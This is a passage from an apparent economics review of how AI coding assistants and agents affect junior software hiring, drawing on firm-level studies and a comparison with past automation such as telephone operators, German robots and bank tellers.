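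A fall of 0.340 in logarithms is a 29 percent fall, because e^(−0.340) = 0.71. The average firm hired about 55 technical workers a quarter before the launch, so a firm that adopted because of its review would hire about 39.

The division also magnifies errors. If reviews also prompted firms to trim their budgets, and this alone lowered hiring by 1 percent, the estimated effect of Copilot would be off by almost 5 points (0.01 ÷ 0.215 = 0.047). Raymond and Dillon looked for such an effect in reviews that took place before Copilot's launch and found none. But that test follows hiring for only two quarters, and after the launch most of the fall came in the third and fourth quarters. Accountant hiring is better evidence against the budget explanation. Firms hired as many accountants after their reviews as before, and a general squeeze would probably have affected accountants too.

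The 29 percent estimate is also imprecise. Its margin of error runs from a 61 percent fall to a 9 percent rise, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that technical hiring fell after reviews is fairly strong, but the evidence on how much it fell at firms that adopted AI coding tools is much weaker.

### Fewer junior coders

The drop in hiring was mostly among junior workers (including interns, trainees and people early in their careers) whose jobs consisted largely of coding. Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read job descriptions written before Copilot and estimate the share of each job that involved writing, testing, explaining or fixing code. The share was 47 percent for software engineers, 36 percent for application developers and 33 percent for data engineers, but only 7 percent for systems engineers.

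The combination of coding share and seniority predicted the fall in hiring, but neither did by itself. Among junior roles, a coding share one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.8 percent lower hiring after a review. Among experienced workers, the coding share made no significant difference. Exposure scores that assign one number to an entire occupation would miss this pattern, because they give junior and experienced software engineers the same score.

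Among firms that adopted AI coding tools because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent. Hiring of experienced software engineers did not change significantly, but the best estimate is a fall of about 15 percent, and the lack of a significant change partly reflects the limited precision of the data. Code-heavy roles made up 72 percent of junior technical hires before Copilot, and the estimates imply that adoption cuts this share to 52 percent. Some beginners may therefore have found work in areas such as infrastructure or security instead.

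Firms also became choosier about experienced software engineers. Three to four quarters after a review, new experienced hires had about 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree, and the share with a graduate degree was 4.7 percentage points higher. Firms hired about 13 percent fewer experienced engineers from outside, while the number of posts they filled from within did not change significantly. Experienced engineers combine coding with designing systems, coordinating teams and taking responsibility for the result. Raymond and Dillon suggest that juniors' coding tasks are easier to separate from the rest of the job and automate. The pattern resembles the accounting-clerk path in Autor and Thompson's work, in which the remaining jobs demand more expertise, but Raymond and Dillon have no data on pay.

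The estimates show no sign that Copilot caused firms to shift hiring abroad, though they are too imprecise to rule it out. Among firms with staff in India, the most common offshore location, hiring there seems to have slowed at least as much as in the home country.

Most firms in the sample would have hired fewer technical workers even without Copilot. Average quarterly technical hiring fell 29 percent between 2022 and 2024, from 55.3 to 39.2 per firm. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10 and 51 percent of that drop to Copilot. The low figure applies the average effect of a review to every firm. The high figure assumes that every firm with Copilot reacted as strongly as those that adopted it because of a review. Interest rates, overhiring during the pandemic and the tax change would have to explain much of the rest. At firms that never bought Copilot, monthly technical hiring also fell,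 from 2.7 to 1.8 percent of technical staff.

The study covers Copilot only up to June 2025, so it measures the effect of coding assistants rather than agents. Agents could strengthen this pattern or extend it to experienced engineers. They could also raise hiring if they make many more software projects worth doing.

### Firms that advertise for AI specialists

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, revised May 2026) studies junior workers in all occupations, using Revelio's records of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. A firm counts as an adopter if it has advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up about 3.7 percent of the sample and had about 16 percent of the jobs.

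Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters relative to other firms in early 2023, and the gap reached about 9 percent after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and kept doing so. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a junior decline of almost the same size when they compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, which removes anything that affects the whole firm equally, such as a loss of funding. Junior workers at adopters left less often than before, so the decline came from slower hiring.

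As in Tucker's hiring data, the decline's early start is a reason to doubt that AI caused it. ChatGPT was only weeks old at the start of 2023, and many of the firms that count as adopters had not yet advertised for an AI specialist. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over soon, but they cannot test this with their data. If firms expected too much of AI, junior hiring may recover. Something other than AI could also have caused the decline, if it hit junior posts at these firms especially hard.

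To date adoption more precisely, Hosseini and Lichtinger also followed each firm from its first advertisement for an AI specialist. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters later and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters. In the eight quarters before the advertisement, it did not differ significantly from that at other firms. This timing is much more consistent with AI as the cause, although an advertisement is only a rough guide to when a firm started using AI. They also found no sign that changes in interest rates affected junior workers at adopters differently, which makes interest rates a less likely explanation.

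Many employees use AI at firms that never advertise for a specialist, so the comparison group includes some firms that use AI. This would normally make the estimated effect too small.

### Firms that spend heavily on AI

Ramp's payment records suggest that AI adoption goes together with more hiring, including of beginners. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matches the AI spending of 21,559 US firms to Revelio's employment records from January 2021 to February 2026. It dates a firm's adoption to the first of three consecutive months in which the firm spends at least $100 on AI products. Heavy users are the third of adopters that spend the most on AI per employee over those three months.

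Over the first two years after adopting AI coding tools, firms that used them heavily had 10.2 percent more employees than they would otherwise have had, and 12.0 percent more entry-level employees. Headcount did not change significantly at firms that used the tools less. The gains extended to engineering, sales, administration and customer service, but were concentrated in the information sector, which includes software publishers.

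Adopters were already larger, more technical and faster growing, so Kharazian and colleagues compared each group of adopters with firms that would later spend at a similar level but had not yet started. This is better than comparing them with firms that never adopt, which produces even larger estimated gains. But firms still choose when to adopt. A startup that has just raised money may buy AI subscriptions and hire staff in the same month, and the method would count the new staff as an effect of AI.

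The measure of heavy use could add to the problem because it divides spending after adoption by headcount before adoption. Suppose two firms with 20 employees each buy AI subscriptions at $30 a person per month. One plans to stay at 20 and pays $600, or $30 per employee. The other is about to hire 10 people, so it buys 30 subscriptions for $900, or $45 per existing employee. The second firm looks like a heavier user only because it was about to grow. This could explain part of the difference in hiring between heavy and light users, even if AI had no effect.

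### How studies of adopters reach opposite results

The studies of Copilot, AI specialists and AI spending all use Revelio's employment records and its ranking of jobs by seniority, so the way they count junior workers is unlikely to explain their conflicting results. The firms they cover and how they identify the effect of AI are more likely explanations.

| Study | What counts as adoption | Comparison firms | Data end | Main result for adopters |
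|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | Buying Copilot | Firms with later contract reviews | June 2025 | Technical hiring −29%, junior software engineers −40% |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertising for a generative-AI specialist | Firms without such an advertisement | March 2025 | Junior employment −9% |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Spending at least $100 a month on AI for three months | Firms with similar AI spending that adopted later | February 2026 | At heavy users, headcount +10% and entry-level headcount +12% |

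AI could also have opposite effects at different kinds of firm. Raymond and Dillon write the labor that a firm needs from one group of workers as

L = m × T ÷ a

where T is the firm's total amount of software work, m is the group's share of it, and a is how much work each member of the group finishes. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks a year. Juniors do 40 percent of them, and each junior finishes 20, so the firm needs 20 juniors. AI then raises each junior's output to 25 tasks, and senior engineers use AI to do some of the juniors' tasks themselves, which cuts the juniors' share to 35 percent. The firm now needs 1,000 × 0.35 ÷ 25 = 14 juniors. If cheaper software also leads it to take on 1,500 tasks, it needs 21.

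Total work probably grows less at established companies than at young ones that are still finding customers. The average firm in the Copilot study is 47 years old and has 8,284 employees, and Raymond and Dillon suggest that smaller or younger firms may respond to cheaper software by expanding. Their 29 percent figure also applies only to firms that wouldn't have bought Copilot without a scheduled meeting. Firms that would have bought it anyway may have had more new projects waiting.

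So far the evidence for lower junior hiring is stronger than the evidence for growth, because contract dates are a more credible source of variation than firms' spending decisions. That stronger evidence covers only coding assistants at large companies. Even there, the firm-level results do not measure the national effect, because junior engineers whom large firms turn away may find jobs at smaller ones, and adopters may win customers from their rivals.

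### Inside an AI company

Firms that make AI may show what happens when agents do much more of the work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer using hiring records, logs of AI use and interviews. The junior share fell from 27 percent in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026 among new technical hires, and from 21 to 14 percent among all technical staff.

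Anthropic tripled in size over the past year, so a smaller share of juniors does not have to mean fewer juniors. If its technical staff also tripled, every 100 technical employees became 300, and the number of juniors among them doubled from 21 to 42. Similarly, if the company now makes three times as many technical hires, it hires as many juniors as before. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) notes that Anthropic does hire more technical staff than it used to. The figures are therefore good evidence of a shift toward experienced workers, but they do not show that the company needs fewer technical workers in total.

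Junior job openings fell especially sharply after December 2025, and this timing suggests that agents contributed. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said that using AI had reduced their hiring, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news summary of the study.

By August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour employees worked. An agent running nonstop would log 168 hours a week, only about four times a 40-hour week, so many employees must run several at once. Like OpenAI's count of agent workdays, the ratio measures how much work people hand over, not how many programmers the agents could replace.

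The need for human attention limits how much the agents get done. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent. This could explain why the company hires experienced people while the junior share falls. If the company is short of people who can decide what agents should do and judge the results, another expert adds more than another beginner.

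Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, so the time agents spend waiting is evidence of a costly shortage of human attention only if the work left undone was valuable.

Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. Adopters added much more code, and coworkers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the researchers caution that engineers did not adopt agents at random times, so busy periods may explain some of the difference.

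Outside researchers have questioned Anthropic's motives. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarizes a Guardian article that appeared when observers expected Anthropic to list its shares soon. In it, Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said that the report came from a company seeking investors and that no outside auditor had checked it. Evidence that agents replace labor could help Anthropic sell its shares and its agents. However, Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, a co-author of the study, wrote in July 2026 that the company's research showed no significant effect of AI on the US labor market.

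A larger weakness is that the hiring figures have no comparison group. A company that triples in a year may need experienced people to set up new teams, whether or not it uses AI. It may also attract more experienced applicants as it becomes better known. This company's employees get new models early and know them unusually well, so other firms may take much longer to change their hiring in the same way, if they ever do.

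### What employers say

Surveys of employers differ even on how many firms use AI. In the studies that Kharazian and colleagues cite, about 69 percent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia use it, according to their senior executives. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put the US figure at about 78 percent in November 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey of US businesses, the figure was between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026.

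Some of the gap comes from how the surveys count firms. Without weighting, a firm with five employees counts as much as one with 50,000. In a Census Bureau supplement covering November 2025 to January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI, but those firms had 32 percent of employment. Results also depend on the wording of the question. The bureau used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and in November 2025 it began asking about any business function. Executives may also say yes if a few employees use a chatbot, so their answers are little evidence of whether AI has replaced any labor. The answers also suggest that many firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison group use AI in some form.

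Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs around AI. This agrees with what Raymond and Dillon found at firms that adopted Copilot. The companies are Anthropic's customers, though, and managers who hire less for several reasons may cite AI because it is the easiest one to give.

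Public explanations for layoffs are even less reliable because they can affect a company's share price and reputation. Investors may prefer to hear that a company has become more efficient than that it hired too many people or lost customers. When Barclays announced plans to cut about 5,000 jobs, roughly 5 percent of its staff, executives cited productivity gains from AI. The union Unite said the bank was using AI as an excuse, according to Bot Mutiny. Critics use the term "AI-washing" for companies crediting AI with cuts they would have made anyway.

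Official forms create the opposite incentive. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that report mass layoffs to tick a box if automation, including AI, contributed to the cuts. No employer ticked it in the first months. This is weak evidence that AI played no part, because a company gains nothing by ticking the box and risks bad publicity. The form also covers only layoffs large enough for the law to require a notice, so a firm that just hires fewer graduates doesn't have to file one.

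### Why layoffs are a poor signal

Firms can cut staff substantially without laying anyone off. Before Copilot's launch, about 1.9 percent of staff left the average firm in Raymond and Dillon's sample each month. If such a firm stopped hiring, it would be about 21 percent smaller after a year (1 − 0.981^12 = 0.21). Some of those departures are layoffs, so the reduction without layoffs would be somewhat smaller, but few firms would need extra layoffs to shrink by a few percent.

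The drop in hiring that researchers find is much smaller than a complete stop. The average firm in the Copilot study had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, or about 212 a year. A 29 percent cut means about 62 fewer hires a year, which would leave the technical staff about 7.5 percent smaller after a year. Technical jobs are about an eighth of all jobs at these firms, so total headcount would be only about 1 percent lower. That loss could easily go unnoticed in headcount data, and it is within the margin of error of Chen and Stratton's finding of no significant employment change at firms that adopted agents.

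Hiring fewer people is usually cheaper than laying people off, which brings severance pay, legal risk and the loss of people who know the company's software. A firm that overestimated AI can also start hiring again more easily than it can win back people it has dismissed. Slower hiring hurts people outside the firm, mostly beginners, who aren't included in layoff counts. Robots had a similar effect in Germany, where most of the adjustment fell on young people entering the labor market, whereas automation in the Netherlands displaced existing workers.

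Layoffs could become more informative if fewer people quit. When jobs elsewhere become scarce, employees stay, and a firm that wants a smaller staff has to wait longer for people to leave. Suppose a firm wants to go from 100 programmers to 90 within a year. If 20 would normally leave, it can hire 10. If only 5 leave, it must stop hiring and lay off 5. Azar and colleagues found that workers in exposed occupations now move to other employers less often, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers leave their jobs less often than in 2022. A later rise in layoffs might therefore mean that firms can no longer shrink fast enough by hiring less, even if demand for programmers is falling no faster than before.

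## Which indicators moved first in past waves of automation?

Hiring of young programmers has weakened while the total number of programmers has held up. Past cases in which machines took over skilled work can help us judge whether weak hiring is an early sign of substitution. A good indicator moves before the number of jobs in the occupation visibly changes, and it seldom moves when no automation is under way.

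An indicator can do well on the first test and still give mostly false warnings. Suppose machines are taking over 10 of 100 occupations. If an indicator gives warnings for 9 of those 10 but also for 20 of the other 90, only 9 of its 29 warnings are right, or 31 percent. If another indicator catches only 6 of the 10 but gives just 2 false warnings, 6 of its 8 warnings are right, or 75 percent.

Past cases are better evidence of how early an indicator moves than of how often it gives a false warning. Economists mostly study occupations that machines did take over, so they find many true warnings. They find false warnings only when they apply the same measure to other years or occupations.

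### Hiring of young workers

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. By the early 1920s they made up about half the workforce of AT&T, the largest US employer. Over the next two decades AT&T installed mechanical switches in exchanges serving more than half of the country, and callers began to dial numbers themselves. AT&T spent two or three years preparing each exchange for a changeover that took minutes.

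*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares 261 cities that switched to mechanical telephone exchanges by 1940 with about 2,600 that did not, all with at most 100,000 people in 1920. It uses the censuses of 1910 to 1940 to count operators among white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mostly recruited. After a city switched, the number of these operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. AT&T automated larger cities first, so the comparison allows for different trends in cities of different sizes. Young women's employment had moved in parallel in the two groups of cities before the switch.

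The number of young telephone operators in a city grew moderately until the city switched to dial service, then began to fall immediately. AT&T could have reduced the number in advance by not hiring, because up to 40 percent of operators left each year. At that rate, 100 operators would have become 22 after three years. But the company needed operators to connect calls until the day of the switch, so hiring did not weaken before the machines arrived. Software firms can postpone a project more easily than a telephone company can postpone a call, so their hiring could fall before agents are able to do the work.

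Young women who could no longer become operators mostly found other work. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share working as waitresses by 0.8 points. The share of all young women who worked did not change detectably, but the margin of error was about 0.8 points either way, slightly more than the 0.66% of young women who lost the chance to be operators.

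Women who were already operators fared worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 of them from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy site to trace those who had changed their names at marriage. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been, a fall of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The collapse in youth hiring was therefore a good sign that demand for operators had fallen, but it didn't show who lost most.

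#### Robots in Germany

Industrial robots spread more gradually. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, studied 402 German regions from 1994 to 2014. They had no regional robot counts, so they estimated them from each region's industries in 1994. A region with many car workers got a high estimate because carmakers installed the most robots. A surge in demand for German cars could raise both robot use and employment, so they predicted German robot use from installations in seven other rich countries.

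Each additional robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and about 2 more jobs elsewhere in the region's economy. Neither estimate is statistically significant under the more cautious of the study's two methods. Records of individual careers show who accounted for the loss in manufacturing.

| Group | Contribution to every 100 manufacturing jobs lost |
|---|---|
| People who started their careers after 1994 | 53 fewer jobs |
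| People who in 1994 worked in another sector or region, or had no job | 30 fewer jobs |
| 1994 manufacturing workers, at other manufacturing plants | 54 fewer jobs |
| 1994 manufacturing workers, at the same plant | 37 more jobs |

Workers who already had manufacturing jobs account for only 17 of the 100 lost jobs, because more of them than expected stayed at their plants, usually in a new occupation. New entrants account for more than half, though this estimate is imprecise. The study compares 1994 with 2014, so it shows who bore the loss but not when hiring began to fall.

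Unions may be part of the reason German employers kept existing staff as robots spread. In regions with above-average union membership, robots raised the number of workers staying at their plants about twice as much as in other regions. Employers may have protected these workers because dismissing them was costly.

#### Automation in Dutch firms

In the Netherlands, existing workers lost earnings when their firms automated. Bessen, Goos, Salomons and van den Berge used records of firms' spending on all kinds of automation from 2000 to 2016. They compared workers at firms that had just made an unusually large investment with workers at firms that would make one later. Existing workers became more likely to leave the firms that automated. Over five years they lost a total of roughly a tenth of one year's earnings, mostly because they worked fewer days. Losses were larger for older workers and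 in smaller firms. Workers at firms that invested in computers had no such losses.

The Dutch result concerns people who already had jobs, so it is compatible with a fall in youth hiring. Researchers therefore have to track departures as well as hiring. Raymond and Dillon consider the early response to GitHub Copilot closer to the German pattern, because firms hired fewer juniors and departures did not rise.

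### Why hiring falls without automation

Hiring reacts strongly to any fall in the number of people a firm needs. Suppose a firm has 100 programmers, 10 of them under 25, and 15 leave in a normal year. If it needs 5 percent fewer programmers, it cuts hiring by a third, from 15 to 10. If half of the missing hires would have been under 25, the firm ends up with a quarter fewer young programmers than it would have had (2.5 of 10), but only about 3 percent fewer older ones (2.5 of 90). The effect is the same whether the cause is an agent, a lost customer or a recession.

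Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested how specific this pattern is to AI. They used government records of employment by age and industry and sorted industries by the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. They compared the change in employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries with the change in other industries, and subtracted the same difference for 35- to 44-year-olds. They repeated the calculation for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and the years after them, before generative AI existed.

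| Change in employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative loss of young workers in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

*The figures cover 21 states. The starting points are averages over four quarters, which for the last column run from late 2021 to autumn 2022.*

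The relative loss was about as large after both recessions as it is now. Applied in 2004 or 2011, this measure would have shown the pattern that many people now attribute to AI. The industries that score highly on AI exposure seem to cut back on young workers in a slump, whatever the cause.

Such a loss is rare outside recessions. Meng and Chen calculated the gap for 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that fell outside the 2007–2009 recession. The middle 95 percent of these gaps were between −8 and +9 percent, compared with −16 percent now. Many of the periods overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 30 separate tests. The US has had no official recession since 2020, so an ordinary recession cannot explain the current gap.

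A slump confined to a few sectors could produce a gap between exposed and unexposed industries even if exposure had no effect. Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure labels among industries in the same broad sector, so that each sector kept the same number of "exposed" industries. The shuffled labels produced a gap at least as large as the real one about 12 percent of the time. So the evidence is weak that exposure itself, rather than belonging to a struggling sector, explains the gap. For programmers, the end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring is an obvious candidate for such a slump.

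Older workers' employment might help to distinguish the effects of AI from those of a slump. In industries exposed to AI, it fell after both earlier recessions but has risen slightly this time, as we would expect if firms used AI to replace only beginners' work. But the rise is too small to be statistically significant, and older workers' employment grew faster in other industries.

### Entry rates and job requirements

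A related indicator is the rate at which people enter an occupation from outside employment. *The Dynamics of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, by Cortes, Jaimovich, Nekarda and Siu, measures how many people moved into and out of US occupations made up mostly of routine tasks, such as clerical and production work. It uses the government's household survey, which interviews the same people in consecutive months. Three changes explain most of the decline in routine employment since the 1980s. Unemployed people became less likely to find routine jobs, people outside the labor force became less likely to take them, and routine workers became more likely to leave the labor force. Changes among the young were especially important.

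Entry into an occupation, like hiring at a firm, changes well before headcount does. If 3 percent of workers leave each month and entry falls by 10 percent, employment eventually ends up 10 percent lower, but it falls only about 3 percent in the first year.

Entry into almost every occupation also falls in a recession, because unemployed people take longer to find any job. A decline that continues through the recovery is better evidence of automation than one seen only during the recession. But waiting for that evidence takes several years, which loses much of the advantage of an early indicator.

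Job advertisements raise the same problem. Hershbein and Kahn's 2018 paper *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* used online advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015 to compare US metropolitan areas that the 2008 recession hit hard with areas that it hit less. Employers in the harder-hit areas raised their education and experience requirements more, and the difference lasted at least until the end of 2015. It was largest for office jobs made up of routine tasks.

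Employers may have raised job requirements in 2010 because the recession had left many people looking for work. Hershbein and Kahn argue that firms were also replacing routine work with machines. They base this on evidence that the requirements stayed high for years and rose along with investment in equipment. If they are right, recessions and automation often come together, and some of the warnings after 2001 and 2008 that seemed false were partly correct. That makes youth hiring look somewhat more reliable as a sign of automation. It also makes the effect of AI harder to separate from the slump in technology hiring after 2022, since firms may have used the slump to reorganize their work.

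The job advertisement data do not show whether requirements rose before employment fell, because they include no advertisements from 2008 or 2009. Firms had raised their requirements by 2010, but routine office work had been shrinking for much longer.

### An aging workforce

If an occupation stops hiring beginners, the average age of its workers rises. In *This Job Is "Getting Old"* (2009), Autor and Dorn argued that occupations grow mainly by hiring young people and shrink mainly by hiring fewer of them. In US data from 1980 to 2005, the workforces of shrinking occupations tended to age faster than those of growing ones. Average age is useful because a census or household survey can measure it without following anyone from job to job.

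The average age of workers in an occupation changes slowly. If an occupation has 40 workers, one at each age from 25 to 64, and a 25-year-old replaces each worker who retires at 65, the average age stays at 44.5. If hiring then stops, there are 39 workers with an average age of 45 after one year, and 35 workers with an average age of 47 after five years. Hiring falls by 100 percent immediately, but the average age rises by only half a year each year, which is easy to miss in a survey.

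Average age is most useful when an occupation is still growing. Telephone companies employed a third more operators in 1930 than in 1920, although about a third of the telephones in AT&T's network had dials by then. Over the same decade, the share of operators who were young women fell by 9 percentage points.

| Census | Operators in the telephone industry | Share who were young women | Operators in other industries | Share who were young women |
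|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 71.8% | 2,400 | 14.4% |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 68.5% | 5,700 | 39.8% |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 59.2% | 22,800 | 41.0% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 27.8% | 41,200 | 22.2% |

*Young women here are white, American-born and aged 16 to 25. The figures come from Feigenbaum and Gross.*

The same table contains an apparent false warning, among the operators of private switchboards at hotels, hospitals and large firms. The share of young women among these operators fell by almost half in the 1930s, yet their number rose by 80 percent. Fewer young people worked by then because more of them finished high school. Among white, American-born women aged 16 to 20, the share with jobs fell from 39 to 28 percent during the decade. This must have caused part of the aging of telephone companies' operators too.

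Dauth and colleagues found that the average age of manufacturing workers rose in German regions with more robots, but the estimate is small and imprecise. Later retirement or longer education can also raise the average age of a whole workforce, so a researcher who uses this indicator for programmers should compare their average age with that of workers in similar occupations.

### Total employment

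National headcount was misleading for longer than any other indicator. In 1930 it still made telephone operators' jobs look safe from dial telephones, because the network was growing so fast that cities without dial service hired more operators than the cities with it lost. The number of operators at telephone companies fell by 16 percent between 1930 and 1940, but by then the Depression was an equally plausible cause.

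The number of bank tellers stayed roughly flat as cash machines spread. According to Bessen's 2015 article *Toil and Technology*, the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to about 13, while the number of urban branches rose by about 43 percent. Together these changes would have reduced the number of tellers by only about 7 percent (1.43 × 13 ÷ 20 = 0.93). Teller employment did not fall steeply until after about 2010, when many customers had begun to bank online or by phone. Economists who cited tellers in 2005 as proof that automation preserves jobs were right about cash machines but could not have known about the later decline.

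The delay was even longer in textiles, where employment grew for over a century before it fell. Bessen reports that steel and automobile employment also grew for many decades before declining.

Headcount can also fall for reasons other than automation, such as import competition. Comparing an occupation with its industry, as Crane and Soto did for historical occupations, removes some of these false warnings, but it cannot show whether customers will eventually stop buying more.

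#### Established firms and new ones

Headcount can also overstate the jobs lost to automation if the data cover mainly established firms. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) studies US employment from 1978 to 1998, when computers spread through offices. Firms that already existed in 1978 had 5.7 million fewer employees by 1998, while firms that started in 1978 or later had 45.7 million employees, 42 percent of the total.

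These totals show how much new firms matter, but they don't isolate the effect of computers, because old firms close and new ones open in any period. Esposito and Zhang therefore compared industries that were more and less exposed to automation, measuring exposure by patents related to the work people did in them. By 1982, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a job loss at established firms equal to about 5 percent of the industry's 1978 employment, and a gain at newer firms of less than 1 percent. By 1998, the loss was about 9 percent and the gain about 6 percent. The 1982 loss is clear, but both 1998 estimates are too imprecise to rely on, so the evidence for a later recovery is only suggestive.

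If the pattern holds for AI, the first measurable effect would be job losses at large, old companies. Many of the best data sets on programmers, including the ADP sample and the one in Raymond and Dillon's Copilot study, leave out new firms or cover mainly old ones. Their results could be correct for the firms they cover and still overstate the fall in total demand for programmers.

How fast a technology spreads also affects how much headcount reveals about automation. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden jump in AI's efficiency immediately cuts the hours that firms hire by 4.6 percent. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of a percent and then recover. A change that small would not be visible in employment statistics, even if AI had replaced a great deal of work and created nearly as much. Their data on US jobs through the first quarter of 2026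 show no relation between industries' AI exposure and job growth, either at established workplaces or at new ones. They point out that their model predicts this result, but that the result would be the same if AI had no effect on jobs.

### Pay

Pay changed late in most of these cases, rising for some people and falling for others. The first US census to ask about income was in 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross used the typical pay of each woman's occupation as a stand-in for her own. Among operators who were still working ten years after the 1920 or 1930 census, those from cities that had switched were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have had. About one in ten had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the switch.

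A government survey from the time tracked the short-term effects on 78 displaced operators from two cities. After a year, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before. The survey is small, but it suggests that pay fell when people changed jobs, not before.

German workers' pay followed the same pattern. Dauth and colleagues tracked people who were aged 22 to 44 and working in manufacturing in 1994. Robots barely changed their average earnings over the next 20 years because gains and losses offset each other. People who stayed at their plants earned more as they moved into new tasks, while those who had to change plants or leave manufacturing earned considerably less.

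Automation's effect on the pay of routine workers in the United States became large only over decades. In a 2022 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation accounts for between 50 and 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure over the previous four decades. Relative wages fell for groups that had specialized in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. Over shorter periods, pay can rise in an occupation that is being automated. Hershbein and Kahn found that relative pay grew after 2008 in the routine office jobs where employers had raised their requirements most, probably because the remaining workers were more skilled.

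Starting pay may react sooner than average pay, as Azar and colleagues found for occupations exposed to AI. The historical studies have no comparable data on starting pay, so its record as an early indicator is unknown. Starting pay also falls in recessions, when more people compete for each job.

### Expert forecasts

Forecasts of automation can come decades before other indicators move. Inventors developed mechanical telephone switching in the 1880s and 1890s, but AT&T did not start to adopt it until the late 1910s and did not finish until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why the process took nearly a century. At first, the machines compared poorly with operators on cost and quality. They became worthwhile as the network grew, because each new subscriber added possible connections and made manual switching more complicated.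 Someone who predicted in 1895 that dial telephones would replace operators would have been right eventually, but not within the next three decades.

AT&T's own engineers made a better forecast by asking a narrower question. In the 1910s they expected the new equipment to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 percent, which is close to the fall of 50 to 80 percent among young operators in smaller cities. But they were forecasting how much labor the equipment would save at each exchange. They could not tell from this that the number of operators in the country would keep rising for another decade, because that depended on how quickly people bought telephones.

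The best-known modern forecast is Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper *The Future of Employment*. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend these judgments to 702 occupations, based on how much each required skills such as persuasion, originality and manual dexterity. They estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were in occupations with at least a 70 percent probability of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

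Later employment has not followed these probabilities closely. Bank tellers had a probability of 98 percent, and their number has since fallen sharply. But employment grew among accountants and auditors (94 percent) and drivers of heavy trucks (79 percent). In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review*, Handel reviewed occupations that commentators often described as at risk and found little evidence that job losses had accelerated or that employment had departed from its earlier trends.

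Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do, not how many people employers would want, so growing employment does not by itself prove them wrong. Their two-decade horizon also runs until 2033, and Handel's review appeared before ChatGPT. Even so, using their probabilities to predict which occupations would shrink first would have produced many errors. Modern exposure scores have the same limitation.

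### How the indicators compare

The ratings below are based on a few cases. Most of the data come from censuses or surveys taken years apart, so the order in which the indicators moved is often uncertain.

| Indicator | How early did it move? | How often does it move without automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring of young workers | Early. It fell at once when exchanges switched to dials, while the national number of operators was still rising. | Often in recessions. Large relative falls are rare in calmer periods. |
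| Entry from outside employment | Early. A fall in entry takes years to show fully in headcount. | Often in recessions. A fall that outlasts the recovery is more telling. |
| Skill requirements in job advertisements | Uncertain. They had risen by 2010, but the data skip 2008 and 2009. | Often when many people are looking for work. |
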